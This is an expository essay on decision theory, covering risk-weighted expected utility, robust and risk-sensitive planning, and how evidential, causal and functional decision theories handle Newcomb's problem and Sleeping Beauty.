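A cautious rule such as risk-weighted expected utility seems to give an agent an attitude to risk in addition to its beliefs and values. But a cautious agent might instead be maximising expected utility with unusual values, or with beliefs that exaggerate the chance of bad outcomes. If either rewriting worked in general, there would be no need to choose between decision rules.

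### The case for a third component

If an act's possible utilities, from lowest to highest, are u₁ to uₙ, its score under Buchak's rule is

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p², a gamble's score is the expected value of the worse result from two independent plays, because p² is the chance that both plays reach a given level.

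Suppose states 1 and 2 again have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Act A yields a utility of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and act D yields 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. With r(p) = p², A scores 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and D scores 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Their expected utilities are 9 and 1.

The main argument for adding r is that people can be cautious for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between no cups and two. The first cannot tolerate more than one cup, while the second would enjoy both cups equally but needs a large possible gain before giving up a guaranteed cup. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only if a second cup adds less utility than the first. Buchak's rule can give the second drinker utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for zero, one and two cups, with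 the risk function r(p) = p², so that the toss scores 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the sure cup scores 1.

The economist Matthew Rabin showed that explaining all caution through utility has strange consequences. If someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Someone who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² also turns down the small bet, because its value is −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, but accepts the large one if the prize is more than $3,000.

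Buchak's rule can also produce Allais's pair of preferences, which no expected utility maximiser can have. Suppose £0, £1 million and £5 million have values of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². The sure million then scores 1, more than the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, which scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. But a 10% chance of £5 million scores 0.02, more than an 11% chance of £1 million, which scores 0.0121.

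This success may depend on leaving out the rest of the person's life. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that Buchak's theory applies only to "grand world" decisions, whose outcomes include everything the person cares about, and that it has difficulty accommodating the usual Allais preferences in those decisions. For example, suppose an unrelated coin toss will decide whether the person also gets something with a utility of 100. The sure million now scores 26 and the gamble scores 26.04, so the preference reverses. This happens because two draws differ on the toss half the time. In those cases the toss alone decides which draw is worse, so the gamble counts at its expected utility of 1.09 instead of its risk-weighted score of 0.9901. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, had already offered two replies, but Thoma and Weisberg find problems with both. The coffee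 drinkers are therefore better evidence for a third component than the Allais preferences are.

### Moving caution into the outcomes

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. He set out the details in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). Utilities there belong to pairs of an outcome and an act, such as "10 from A". The utility of a pair is the utility the outcome would have if it were guaranteed, multiplied by

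s = (r(chance of at least this utility) − r(chance of more than this utility)) / (chance of exactly this utility)

The numerator is the outcome's weight under Buchak's rule, and the denominator is its probability. Expected utility multiplies by the probability, which cancels the denominator and gives Buchak's score. For "10 from A", s is 0.81/0.9 = 0.9, so the pair is worth 9. For "10 from D", s is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, so the pair is worth 1. The expected utilities are then 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, as before. Pettigrew finds this psychologically natural, because a cautious person who wins 10 from a long shot knows how easily they could have got nothing.

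Buchak had argued that no such redescription could work. If any pair can have any utility, the utilities can fit far too many preferences. If an outcome's utility instead depends on its place in the act's ranking, ties cause a contradiction. Suppose an act gives a 30% chance of an outcome with utility 3, a 40% chance of one with utility 6, and 20% and 10% chances of two different prizes, each with utility 5. The 20% prize gets a redescribed utility of 6 if we rank it below the other prize and 5 if we rank it above, although nothing favours either order. Pettigrew avoids this by treating equally good outcomes as one, which gives both prizes a redescribed utility of 5.5. Buchak accepts that this solves the problem.

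Her new objection is that his utilities don't give a stable order. Under her rule, subtracting the same number from every utility leaves all preferences unchanged, just as moving the zero of a temperature scale changes no temperature. But it can change the order of Pettigrew's pairs. For the same act:

| Utilities if guaranteed | Utilities of the pairs | Order of the pairs, best first |
|---|---|---|
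| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | Middle, lowest, highest |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | Middle, highest, lowest |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | Highest, middle, lowest |

If there is a fact about which pair the agent likes best, these numbers can't represent it.

The objection works against Pettigrew's formula but not against redescription in general. Instead of multiplying, we could add the same penalty to the value of each of an act's outcomes, equal to the act's risk-weighted score minus its expected utility. For A the penalty is −0.9, so its outcomes are worth 9.1 and −0.9, and its expected utility is 8.1. Moving the zero of the scale now shifts every pair's value by the same amount, which preserves their order. Allais similarly treated a gamble's riskiness as something to weigh against its expected utility.

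More seriously, both formulas put probabilities inside the utilities. If new evidence lowers the probability of state 1 from 0.9 to 0.5, Pettigrew's utility for "10 from A" falls from 9 to 5, even though the agent's tastes are the same. We would have to rewrite the value model whenever the agent's beliefs changed. So redescription can remove the separate risk function only by giving up the separation between beliefs and values.

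Buchak also objects that utility should measure how much someone values their ends, whereas an act is only a means. Pettigrew replies with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which it is not irrational to think a prisoner's death worse if you kill him yourself than if a firing squad does. The case shows that people can care about how an outcome comes about. But the redescribed value of winning 10 depends on the chance of winning it, while the badness of killing someone need not depend on how likely he was to die anyway.

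### When every ranking fits expected utility

If any pair of probabilities and utilities is allowed, expected utility rules out almost no preferences. Suppose someone prefers D to A. If we assign a utility of 1 to both outcomes of D and 0 to both outcomes of A, D has the higher expected utility whatever the probabilities are. The same method works for any ranking of acts that we can represent with numbers. If the description of an outcome can mention which other acts were available, we can even accommodate circular preferences.

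This flexibility would make choices useless as evidence. Any probability function would fit them, and because each pair belongs to only one act, we could infer nothing from a person's preference between two acts about how they rank others. Buchak calls this belief and desire proliferation.

Pettigrew avoids this problem by requiring the utilities of pairs to come from a risk function r in the way described above. He proves that, with this requirement, preferences satisfying Buchak's axioms determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities up to a choice of scale for guaranteed outcomes. But the requirement means his theory still needs r. Both theories multiply the same three numbers (probability, s and utility), but Buchak combines s with the probability, while Pettigrew combines it with the utility.

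We can test more modest redescriptions. One explanation of the Allais preferences is that getting nothing hurts more after turning down a sure million, so the outcome should be described as "nothing, with regret". To check this, we could ask people to choose for a stranger who will never learn what the alternative was. If they still have the Allais preferences, the stranger's regret can't be the explanation.

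Redescription can also make utility harder to measure. Savage's theorem would need preferences about a guaranteed "10 by a lucky win", which is impossible because a guaranteed win involves no luck. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson avoid this problem by using Jeffrey's theory, in which values belong to propositions. Their propositions can describe what would have happened under another choice, so an agent can assign a low value to "I got nothing, and I would have been guaranteed something if I had chosen differently". This is a coherent way to keep expected utility, but it requires a much larger value model than a list of prizes.

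### Moving caution into the probabilities

We could change the probability of winning 10 instead of its utility. A's score of 8.1 is its expected utility if state 2 has a probability of 0.19, and D's score of 0.1 is its expected utility if that probability is 0.01. The agent treats state 2 as more likely when its outcome is bad and less likely when its outcome is good.

No single distribution can give both A and D expected utilities equal to their risk-weighted scores. The utilities of A and D add up to 10 in every state, so their expected utilities under any one distribution also add up to 10, but their risk-weighted scores add up to 8.2.

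The same is true of conditional value at risk, a measure that banking regulators use. At level α, it is the average result in the worst α of cases. For an act that pays xᵢ in state i, which has probability pᵢ, this equals the lowest expectation under any distribution q that satisfies

qᵢ ≤ pᵢ / α for every state i

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, state this equality, known as the dual form, for rewards. To prove it, let z be the payoff at which the worst α of cases ends. For every permitted q,

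sum of qᵢxᵢ = z − sum of qᵢ(z − xᵢ) ≥ z − (1/α) × sum of pᵢ × max(z − xᵢ, 0)

The inequality holds because dropping the states that pay more than z can only lower the total, and no qᵢ can exceed pᵢ/α. The right-hand side is the average of the worst α of cases, which are all the states that pay less than z, plus enough probability at z to bring the total to α. The weights qᵢ reach this minimum when they equal pᵢ/α in every state that pays less than z and 0 in every state that pays more, with the remaining weight on states that pay exactly z.

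If α is 0.2 in the example, the weight on state 2 can be at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, while state 1 can have all the weight.

| Act | Expected utility | Score with r(p) = p² | Weight on state 2 | Worst-fifth average | Weight on state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 9 | 8.1 | 0.19 | 5 | 0.5 |
| D (0, 10) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Rewriting the worst-fifth rule as probabilities requires the whole set of permitted distributions and an instruction to take the minimum expected utility for each act, so the caution remains in the decision rule. Giving an ordinary expected utility maximiser only the pessimistic distribution for A would not reproduce the rule's preferences. With equal weights on the two states, that agent would be indifferent between A and D, although the worst-fifth rule strongly prefers A.

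Buchak's rule has a similar form. It is the Choquet rule with r(P(E)) as the degree of belief in each event E. The economist David Schmeidler showed that a Choquet score equals the lowest expected utility over a set of distributions if the degrees of belief are convex, meaning that for all events E and F,

Bel(E) + Bel(F) ≤ Bel(E and F) + Bel(E or F)

The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least its degree of belief. With r(p) = p², the degrees are 0.81 for state 1 and 0.01 for state 2, so state 2 can have any probability from 0.01 to 0.19. The lowest expected utilities are then 8.1 for A and 0.1 for D. This works for any convex r, and cautious risk functions are convex. For r(p) = √p, which favours long shots, we would have to take the highest expected utility instead.

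The agent can be certain that the probability of state 2 is 0.1, so the range from 0.01 to 0.19 does not represent doubt about that probability. If the probability were 0.5, the range would run from 0.25 to 0.75.

### Whether a set of distributions is a belief

Some sets of distributions do seem to represent doubt. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under expected utility, the first preference requires the probability of black to be below 1/3, and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

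Maxmin expected utility can explain both preferences. Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in 1989 that preferences satisfying their axioms fit this rule with exactly one closed and convex set of distributions. It is tempting to treat this set as the person's beliefs. But the same choices can come from different sets if we also change the rule, as in this example with a prize worth 1:

| Black balls considered possible | Rule | Bet on black | Bet on red or yellow |
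|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 | Lowest expected utility | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 60 | 5/6 of the lowest plus 1/6 of the highest | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 60, with a best estimate of 30 | 2/3 of the lowest plus 1/3 of the best estimate | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The bets on red and on "black or yellow" are worth 0.33 and 0.67 in every row. The three descriptions also give the same values for all other bets on the colours, because an act's expected utility changes linearly with the number of black balls. A person might therefore be very pessimistic about a moderate range of possibilities or moderately pessimistic about the full range, and we could not tell which from their bets on this urn.

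Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proposed a way to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from their attitude to it. They call one act unambiguously better than another if the person still prefers it whenever we mix both acts, in the same proportions, with any third act. These preferences determine a set of distributions, and whatever else affects the person's choices counts as attitude. But all three rows of the table describe the same preferences, so the method gives the same set for each, 10 to 50 black balls, even if the person is considering every number from 0 to 60. The set is a well-defined summary of the person's behaviour, but it may not describe their beliefs.

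Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji instead assign probabilities to the possible distributions. An act's score is the average of φ(expected utility) over those distributions. If the function φ flattens out at higher values, it represents dislike of ambiguity. Suppose the person thinks the urn is equally likely to contain 0 or 60 black balls, and φ is the square root. Betting on red scores √(1/3) = 0.58, and betting on black scores half of √(2/3), or 0.41. "Black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.79, so this model also produces both preferences. It separates the person's beliefs, which are represented by the probabilities, from their attitude to ambiguity, which is represented by φ.

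Larry Epstein objected that the foundations of this model don't support such a clean division. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji identify the probabilities using bets on which distribution is correct, and assume that people evaluate those bets by expected utility, unaffected by ambiguity. But someone who dislikes betting on colours with unknown odds may equally dislike betting on what the urn contains.

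A person's information about the urn gives us evidence about their beliefs that their bets do not. If they have heard and understood that the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, we have a reason to prefer the rows of the table with the full range. This assumes that we can learn about beliefs from a person's information as well as from their choices.

### A penalty for departing from the model

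The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a related approach from engineering for decision-makers who have a probability model but don't fully trust it. The agent considers every alternative distribution q, but each one carries a penalty for how far it departs from the model p. An act's score is

minimum over q of (expected utility under q + θ × KL(q, p))

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of qᵢ × log(qᵢ/pᵢ), and a smaller θ means less trust in the model. The minimising q gives each state a weight proportional to pᵢ × e^(−uᵢ/θ). Substituting this into the formula gives

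score = −θ × log(sum of pᵢ × e^(−uᵢ/θ))

With θ = 5, A scores 7.5 with a weight of 0.45 on state 2, and D scores 0.45 with a weight of 0.015 on state 2.

Unlike the scores from Buchak's rule, these scores rank acts the same way as an ordinary expected utility. We can keep the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and replace each utility u with −e^(−u/θ). A payoff of 10 is then worth about −0.14 and a payoff of 0 is worth −1, whichever act it comes from. This is possible because the ranking satisfies the independence axiom. Caution that violates independence, such as that of r(p) = p², can't be represented in the utilities of ordinary outcomes.

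So the same preferences could belong to someone who distrusts their model or to someone who gets less and less from each extra unit of payoff. Bets with different sources of uncertainty could distinguish the two. Someone who distrusts a weather forecast but not a pair of dice should be more cautious about bets on rain than about dice bets with the same stated odds, while someone who only gets less from each extra unit should treat both kinds of bet alike.

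A penalty on distant distributions is closely related to a limit on their distance. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the two are equivalent for a broad class of risk measures, with the risk parameter acting as the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. But the matching limit can differ from act to act. With θ = 5, it is a divergence of 0.41 for A and 0.06 for D, so a rule with one fixed limit may rank some acts differently than the penalty does.

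### Planning over many steps

Researchers in machine planning have proved similar equivalences for Markov decision processes. In these, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward or penalty, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on its current state and action. A risk-sensitive planner takes these probabilities as given but gives extra weight to bad results. A robust planner considers a set of possible probabilities and plans for the worst of them.

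Osogami (2012) proved in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes* that minimising expected exponential cost is equivalent to robust planning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. This is the many-step version of the result for A and D. He also proved that reapplying certain risk measures at each step is equivalent to robust planning over a suitable set of probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026) treats risk-averse planning in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* as one of several models connected to robust planning, along with games against an opponent.

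In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved that the conditional value at risk of the total cost, which is the average over the worst fraction α of paths, equals the highest expected total cost an adversary can cause by multiplying the probabilities of moves between states. The product of these multipliers along any complete path can be at most 1/α.

Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of breaking down on each of two days, independently, and each breakdown costs 10. There is a 1% chance of two breakdowns and an 18% chance of exactly one. The worst tenth of cases consists of the 1% with two breakdowns and another 9% with one, so its average cost is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10)/0.1 = 11. An adversary with a total budget of 10 can raise the chance of two breakdowns from 1% to 10% and make exactly one breakdown happen the rest of the time, which also gives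 an average cost of 11. If the adversary got a new budget of 10 each day, it could make both breakdowns certain, raising the average cost to 20. Applying the risk measure afresh at each step has the same effect, and Chow and colleagues consider this approach very conservative.

They also proposed an algorithm meant to find the best policy for every α at once. It finds the best action for each combination of state and remaining adversary budget. Hau and colleagues later showed that it can choose the wrong policy, however finely it discretizes the budget. It fails because it lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has divided the budget between states, when the adversary should be responding to the agent's complete policy. The method does work for evaluating a fixed policy.

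Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that a better algorithm of the same kind could not fix this. In their example, the best action in a certain state is different for starting levels of α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But the updated level is 0.5 in all three cases when the agent reaches that state, so a policy that depends only on the state and the updated level cannot choose the best action for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each attitude to risk.

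A risk-sensitive planner and a robust planner can choose the same policy but have different reasons to change it. Suppose one engineer is sure that a machine has a 10% chance of breaking down each day and wants protection against the worst tenth of cases. Another cares only about average cost but suspects that the 10% estimate is wrong, and allows for this by giving the adversary the same budget. After 1,000 days with about 100 breakdowns, the engineer who doubted the estimate should reduce the budget, but the one who wanted protection against bad luck has no reason to.

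## Decisions in which the model of the world includes the chooser

An engineer can make a machine more cautious without changing its forecast of how often it will break down, but some forecasts depend on how the machine chooses. Suppose a predictor has studied the machine and leaves it a large reward only if she expects it to turn down a small prize. If the machine's rule is to take every prize, an accurate probability model gives the large reward a low probability. If the engineer then installs a rule that turns the small prize down, that probability will be too low.

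Copies and common causes create similar problems. Two copies of a program usually choose alike, so a forecast of what one copy will do depends on the rule that both follow. If a gene influences both what someone chooses and whether they fall ill, their choice is evidence about their health but doesn't affect it. Some of these situations are realistic. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, mention programs that run on many devices without sharing information, and programs that another agent simulates to check that they are trustworthy.

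If the model included a separate probability of the reward for each act, it could stay the same when the decision rule changes. But "the probability of the reward if the machine takes the prize" can mean several things, and decision theorists disagree about which meaning matters for choice.

### Three ways to suppose an act

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing a clear box that contains $1,000 and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, and otherwise has left it empty.

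Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by supposing the agent learns that it will perform that act. Learning that it will take only the closed box would be good news, because the box would then almost certainly be full, so the evidential agent takes only that box.

Causal decision theory compares acts by holding fixed everything they don't cause. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so the causal agent takes both.

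Functional decision theory treats the agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function. It evaluates each option by supposing that the function outputs that option, and that anything else computing the same function does too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if the sum were different, both would display a different result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator, so an agent that follows the theory takes one box.

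The evidential and functional theories give different answers to the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers have the lesion. The chance of avoiding cancer is then 10.8% given smoking and 89.2% given not smoking, so smoking scores 109,000 under evidential theory and refraining scores 892,000. Under causal theory, the chance is the same for both acts, so smoking comes out 1,000 ahead. Functional theory gives the same result as causal theory because a lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision.

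| Theory | What it needs from the model | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | The probability of each state given each act | One box | Refrain |
| Causal | A causal graph, which shows what affects what | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Functional | Facts about what depends on the output of the agent's decision function | One box | Smoke |

This matters for sense 3 of separability, whether a model built without knowledge of the rule can be used with any rule. A list of conditional probabilities is enough for an evidential agent but not for a causal one, who needs to know whether smoking causes cancer or only accompanies it. A causal graph may not be enough for a functional agent. In both problems, something that the act can't affect determines whether the agent gets the million, and only the functional agent needs to know whether that thing is a prediction or a lesion.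 A builder could try to include all three kinds of information, but there is no agreed method for working out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

Defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that one could equally invent a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides. They add that a causal agent would willingly bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the prediction, but would never bind itself not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

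Changing an agent's beliefs can sometimes change its choice in the same way as changing its decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose the lesion affects behaviour only by causing a craving, and the agent notices whether it has the craving. Smoking then gives the agent no further evidence about the lesion, so an evidential agent smokes, as a causal agent would. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this argument, known as the tickle defence, to defend evidential decision theory.

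### One formula for two theories

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, shows that evidential and causal theory can share the formula

V(a) = sum over all states s of P(s ‖ a) × u(a, s)

Here P(s ‖ a) is the probability of state s on the supposition that the agent performs act a. For an evidential agent it is the ordinary conditional probability, and for a causal agent it is the probability that s would obtain if the agent did a. Joyce requires three things of any kind of supposition:

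- Supposing an act gives probabilities that obey the usual laws.
- The supposed act itself has probability 1.
- A state is at least as likely on the supposition of an act as the state and the act together were beforehand.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, and so gives the closed box a 50% chance of being full. If we suppose that it takes one box, the evidential probability that the box is full is 0.99 and the causal probability is 0.5. Both meet the third condition, because before making that supposition, the probability that the agent takes one box and the box is full was 0.495.

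Joyce's theorem starts from two rankings, one of how likely things are under various suppositions and one of how desirable they are. If both rankings satisfy his axioms, exactly one supposition function and one utility function represent them, apart from the choice of scale for utility. An additional condition on the likelihood ranking makes the theory evidential or causal. Joyce concludes that the two theories disagree about the epistemic perspective from which an agent should evaluate its acts, rather than offering rival accounts of value.

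Joyce's representation theorem supports separability in one respect, since one can replace evidential supposition with causal supposition without changing the utilities. But the theorem assumes this independence, because one of its axioms is that supposing something never changes how much the agent wants a fully described outcome. The theorem also takes both beliefs and preferences as inputs. Joyce thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, but a constructivist, who thinks beliefs are only a way of describing preferences, would reject beliefs as a separate input.

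The theorem also leaves open whether the supposition rule belongs to the probability model or the decision rule. If the model contains the suppositional probabilities P(s ‖ a), an agent that switches from evidential to causal theory changes its model and still maximises expected utility. If the model contains only ordinary probabilities and a causal graph, the same switch leaves the model unchanged but alters how the agent calculates expected utility from it.

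### A cautious agent in Newcomb's problem

We can also keep the supposition rule and change how the agent scores gambles, for example by using Buchak's rule with r(p) = p².

Under causal supposition, the closed box has the same chance q of being full whatever the agent does. Taking one box scores r(q) × 1,000,000, and taking both scores 1,000 + r(q) × 1,000,000. Taking both is therefore better by 1,000 for any chance q and any attitude to risk r.

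On functional supposition, the chance that the closed box is full is 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both:

one box: 0.99² × 1,000,000 = 980,100

both boxes: 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 1,100

The table compares three scoring rules. The causal columns assume a 50% chance that the box is full. Evidential supposition gives the same scores as functional supposition.

| Scoring rule | Causal, one box | Causal, both | Functional, one box | Functional, both |
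|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 500,000 | **501,000** | **990,000** | 11,000 |
| r(p) = p² | 250,000 | **251,000** | **980,100** | 1,100 |
| Maximin | 0 | **1,000** | 0 | **1,000** |

A functional agent takes both boxes only if r(0.99) − r(0.01) is less than 0.001. This requires extreme caution, such as r(p) = p⁶⁸⁸, or extreme optimism, such as treating any chance of the million as a certainty. The risk function r(p) = p² always leads to the same choice between these boxes as expected utility, however accurate the predictor is. If she is right with probability p, the difference in weights is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, which is also the difference under expected utility.

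The scoring rule and the supposition rule are therefore separate components in this problem, and the supposition rule usually determines the choice. But an observer who sees someone take both boxes can't be sure why, because the person might be using causal supposition, or maximin with any of the three supposition rules.

### Sleeping Beauty

In Newcomb's problem, the theories start from the same description of the predictor's accuracy. The Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000, has led to a dispute about the probabilities themselves. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after making her forget the first awakening. When she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is. The dispute is over how confident she should then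 be that the coin landed heads.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, halfers give heads a probability of 1/2, because Beauty knew in advance that she would wake up and so has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders give it 1/3, because only a third of awakenings would follow heads if researchers repeated the experiment many times.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns this into a decision by offering Beauty, at every awakening, a coupon that costs x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants to maximise her total winnings. If she is a causal agent, she counts only the coupon in front of her. An evidential agent reasons that she makes the same choice on both days if the coin landed tails, so she counts the gain from tails twice.

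| Beauty's beliefs and theory | Expected gain from buying | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, causal | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 2/3 |
| Halfer, evidential | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 2/3 |
| Halfer, causal | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 1/2 |
| Thirder, evidential | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 4/5 |

The second awakening should count once in the calculation. The causal thirder includes it in the probability of tails, and the evidential halfer includes it in the payoff. The causal halfer leaves it out, and the evidential thirder counts it twice by including it in both the probability and the payoff.

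If Beauty could set her maximum price on Sunday, she would choose 2/3, because buying at price x on every awakening has an expected gain of 1 − 1.5x, which is positive only below 2/3. The causal halfer would refuse to buy at 0.60, although buying at every awakening would gain her an average of 0.10 over the experiment. The evidential thirder would buy at 0.75 and lose an average of 0.125.

The other two combinations can even guarantee a loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one for causal halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can buy a bet that gains 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At every awakening, she can buy a bet that gains 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A causal halfer regards both as fair, so a tiny bonus would persuade her to accept them. She then loses 5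 whether the coin lands heads (−15 + 10) or tails (15 − 20). An evidential halfer refuses the second bet because she expects to lose 20 on tails and gain only 10 on heads.

Rachael Briggs found a similar Dutch book for evidential thirders. In 2010 Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books when Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Briggs concluded that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers. If that is right, Beauty's decision theory constrains what she should believe about the coin, so rationality in one part does constrain the others (sense 4 of separability).

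Armstrong instead concludes that an observer can't deduce either Beauty's probabilities or her decision theory from what she does, because the two safe combinations generally lead to the same acts. He suggests that probability is the wrong tool for questions about which awakening one is in.

### How far the equivalence goes

Armstrong's own theory uses only the coin's 1/2 chance, Beauty's values and the fact that her copies choose alike. Under this theory, her price also depends on how she values the two awakenings. If she cares about total winnings, she pays up to 2/3. If she treats the awakenings as different people and cares about their average winnings, she pays up to 1/2, like a causal halfer. If her average also includes other people, whom the bet doesn't affect, she pays up to about 0.57 with one other person and 0.65 with ten. A price of 1/2 could therefore reflect her probabilities,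 her way of supposing acts or her values.

An observer can still learn more by changing the experiment. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a version in which Beauty always wakes on both days. One coin decides whether her Monday room is white or black, and a second decides whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. If she wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and in two of them the second coin landed "opposite". Conitzer argues that halfers and thirders should therefore both assign "opposite" a probability of 2/3.

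In every white or black room, Beauty can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin landed "opposite". A causal agent refuses, because the expected return is only 22. An evidential agent reasons that she would make the same choice in a black room, since the two colours play identical roles. If the coin landed "opposite", she gains 9 twice. So she values the bet at

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

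and accepts. A bet on Sunday that costs 20 and returns 42 if the coin landed "grey" completes a Dutch book, and she loses 2 whatever happens.

This weakens the claim that an observer can't tell the two safe combinations apart. The observer could use the coloured rooms to find out how Beauty supposes acts, then work out her probability of tails from the price she would pay for Armstrong's coupon. But the method assumes that an evidential Beauty treats her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks it would be strange if she didn't, just as it would be strange to see Kim being kind to someone on her left and conclude that she is kind only to people on her left.

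The combinations can also differ when the agent has to randomise. In a simplified version of an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a forgetful player makes up to two choices between Left, Centre and Right and can't tell the first from the second. The player gets 5 for choosing Left and then Right, and nothing otherwise. A causal thirder who expects to choose Centre every time has no reason to change, because changing one choice can't produce the winning sequence. An evidential halfer would switch to tossing a coin between Left and Right at each choice, which has an expected payoff of 1.25. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the best plan made in advance always satisfies both combinations, but a plan that satisfies only the causal one can be much worse.

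Some philosophers try to settle Beauty's probabilities without appealing to bets. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that she dreams during the experiment and, while dreaming, gives heads a probability of 1/2. According to principles of belief that followers of the halfer David Lewis accept, learning that the researchers have woken her today should lower this probability. Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that being vulnerable to a Dutch book doesn't necessarily make a halfer irrational. If either kind of argument works, we can judge Beauty's beliefs at least partly without considering how she would bet.

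Decision problems might also show which belief is right without settling which decision theory is right. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Conitzer discusses a game by the philosopher James Shaw. Shaw argues that halfers choose correctly in this game and thirders don't, under both causal and evidential decision theory.

It is reasonable to doubt Armstrong's inference that there is no correct probability because we can't infer one from these bets. The same reasoning would cast doubt on ordinary beliefs about rain whenever someone's utilities are unknown. But beliefs about rain can be checked independently, since it should rain on about 30% of the days to which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance. For Beauty, this check gives two answers, because heads comes up in half of the experiments but precedes only a third of the awakenings. Her beliefs about which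 awakening she is in are therefore harder to separate from her decision rule than her undisputed belief that the coin is fair.

### Beliefs about being a simulation

An observer might hope to find out Beauty's decision theory by giving her Newcomb's problem, in which there seems to be no doubt about who or when she is. But perhaps there is. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that a causal agent who thinks these possibilities are equally likely should take one box. If it is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the closed box, which is worth 1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs 1,000. The expected advantage is

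0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem might be an evidential agent, a functional agent or a causal agent with unusual beliefs. The smoking lesion problem is a better test of which decision rule an agent uses, because the lesion doesn't simulate the agent.

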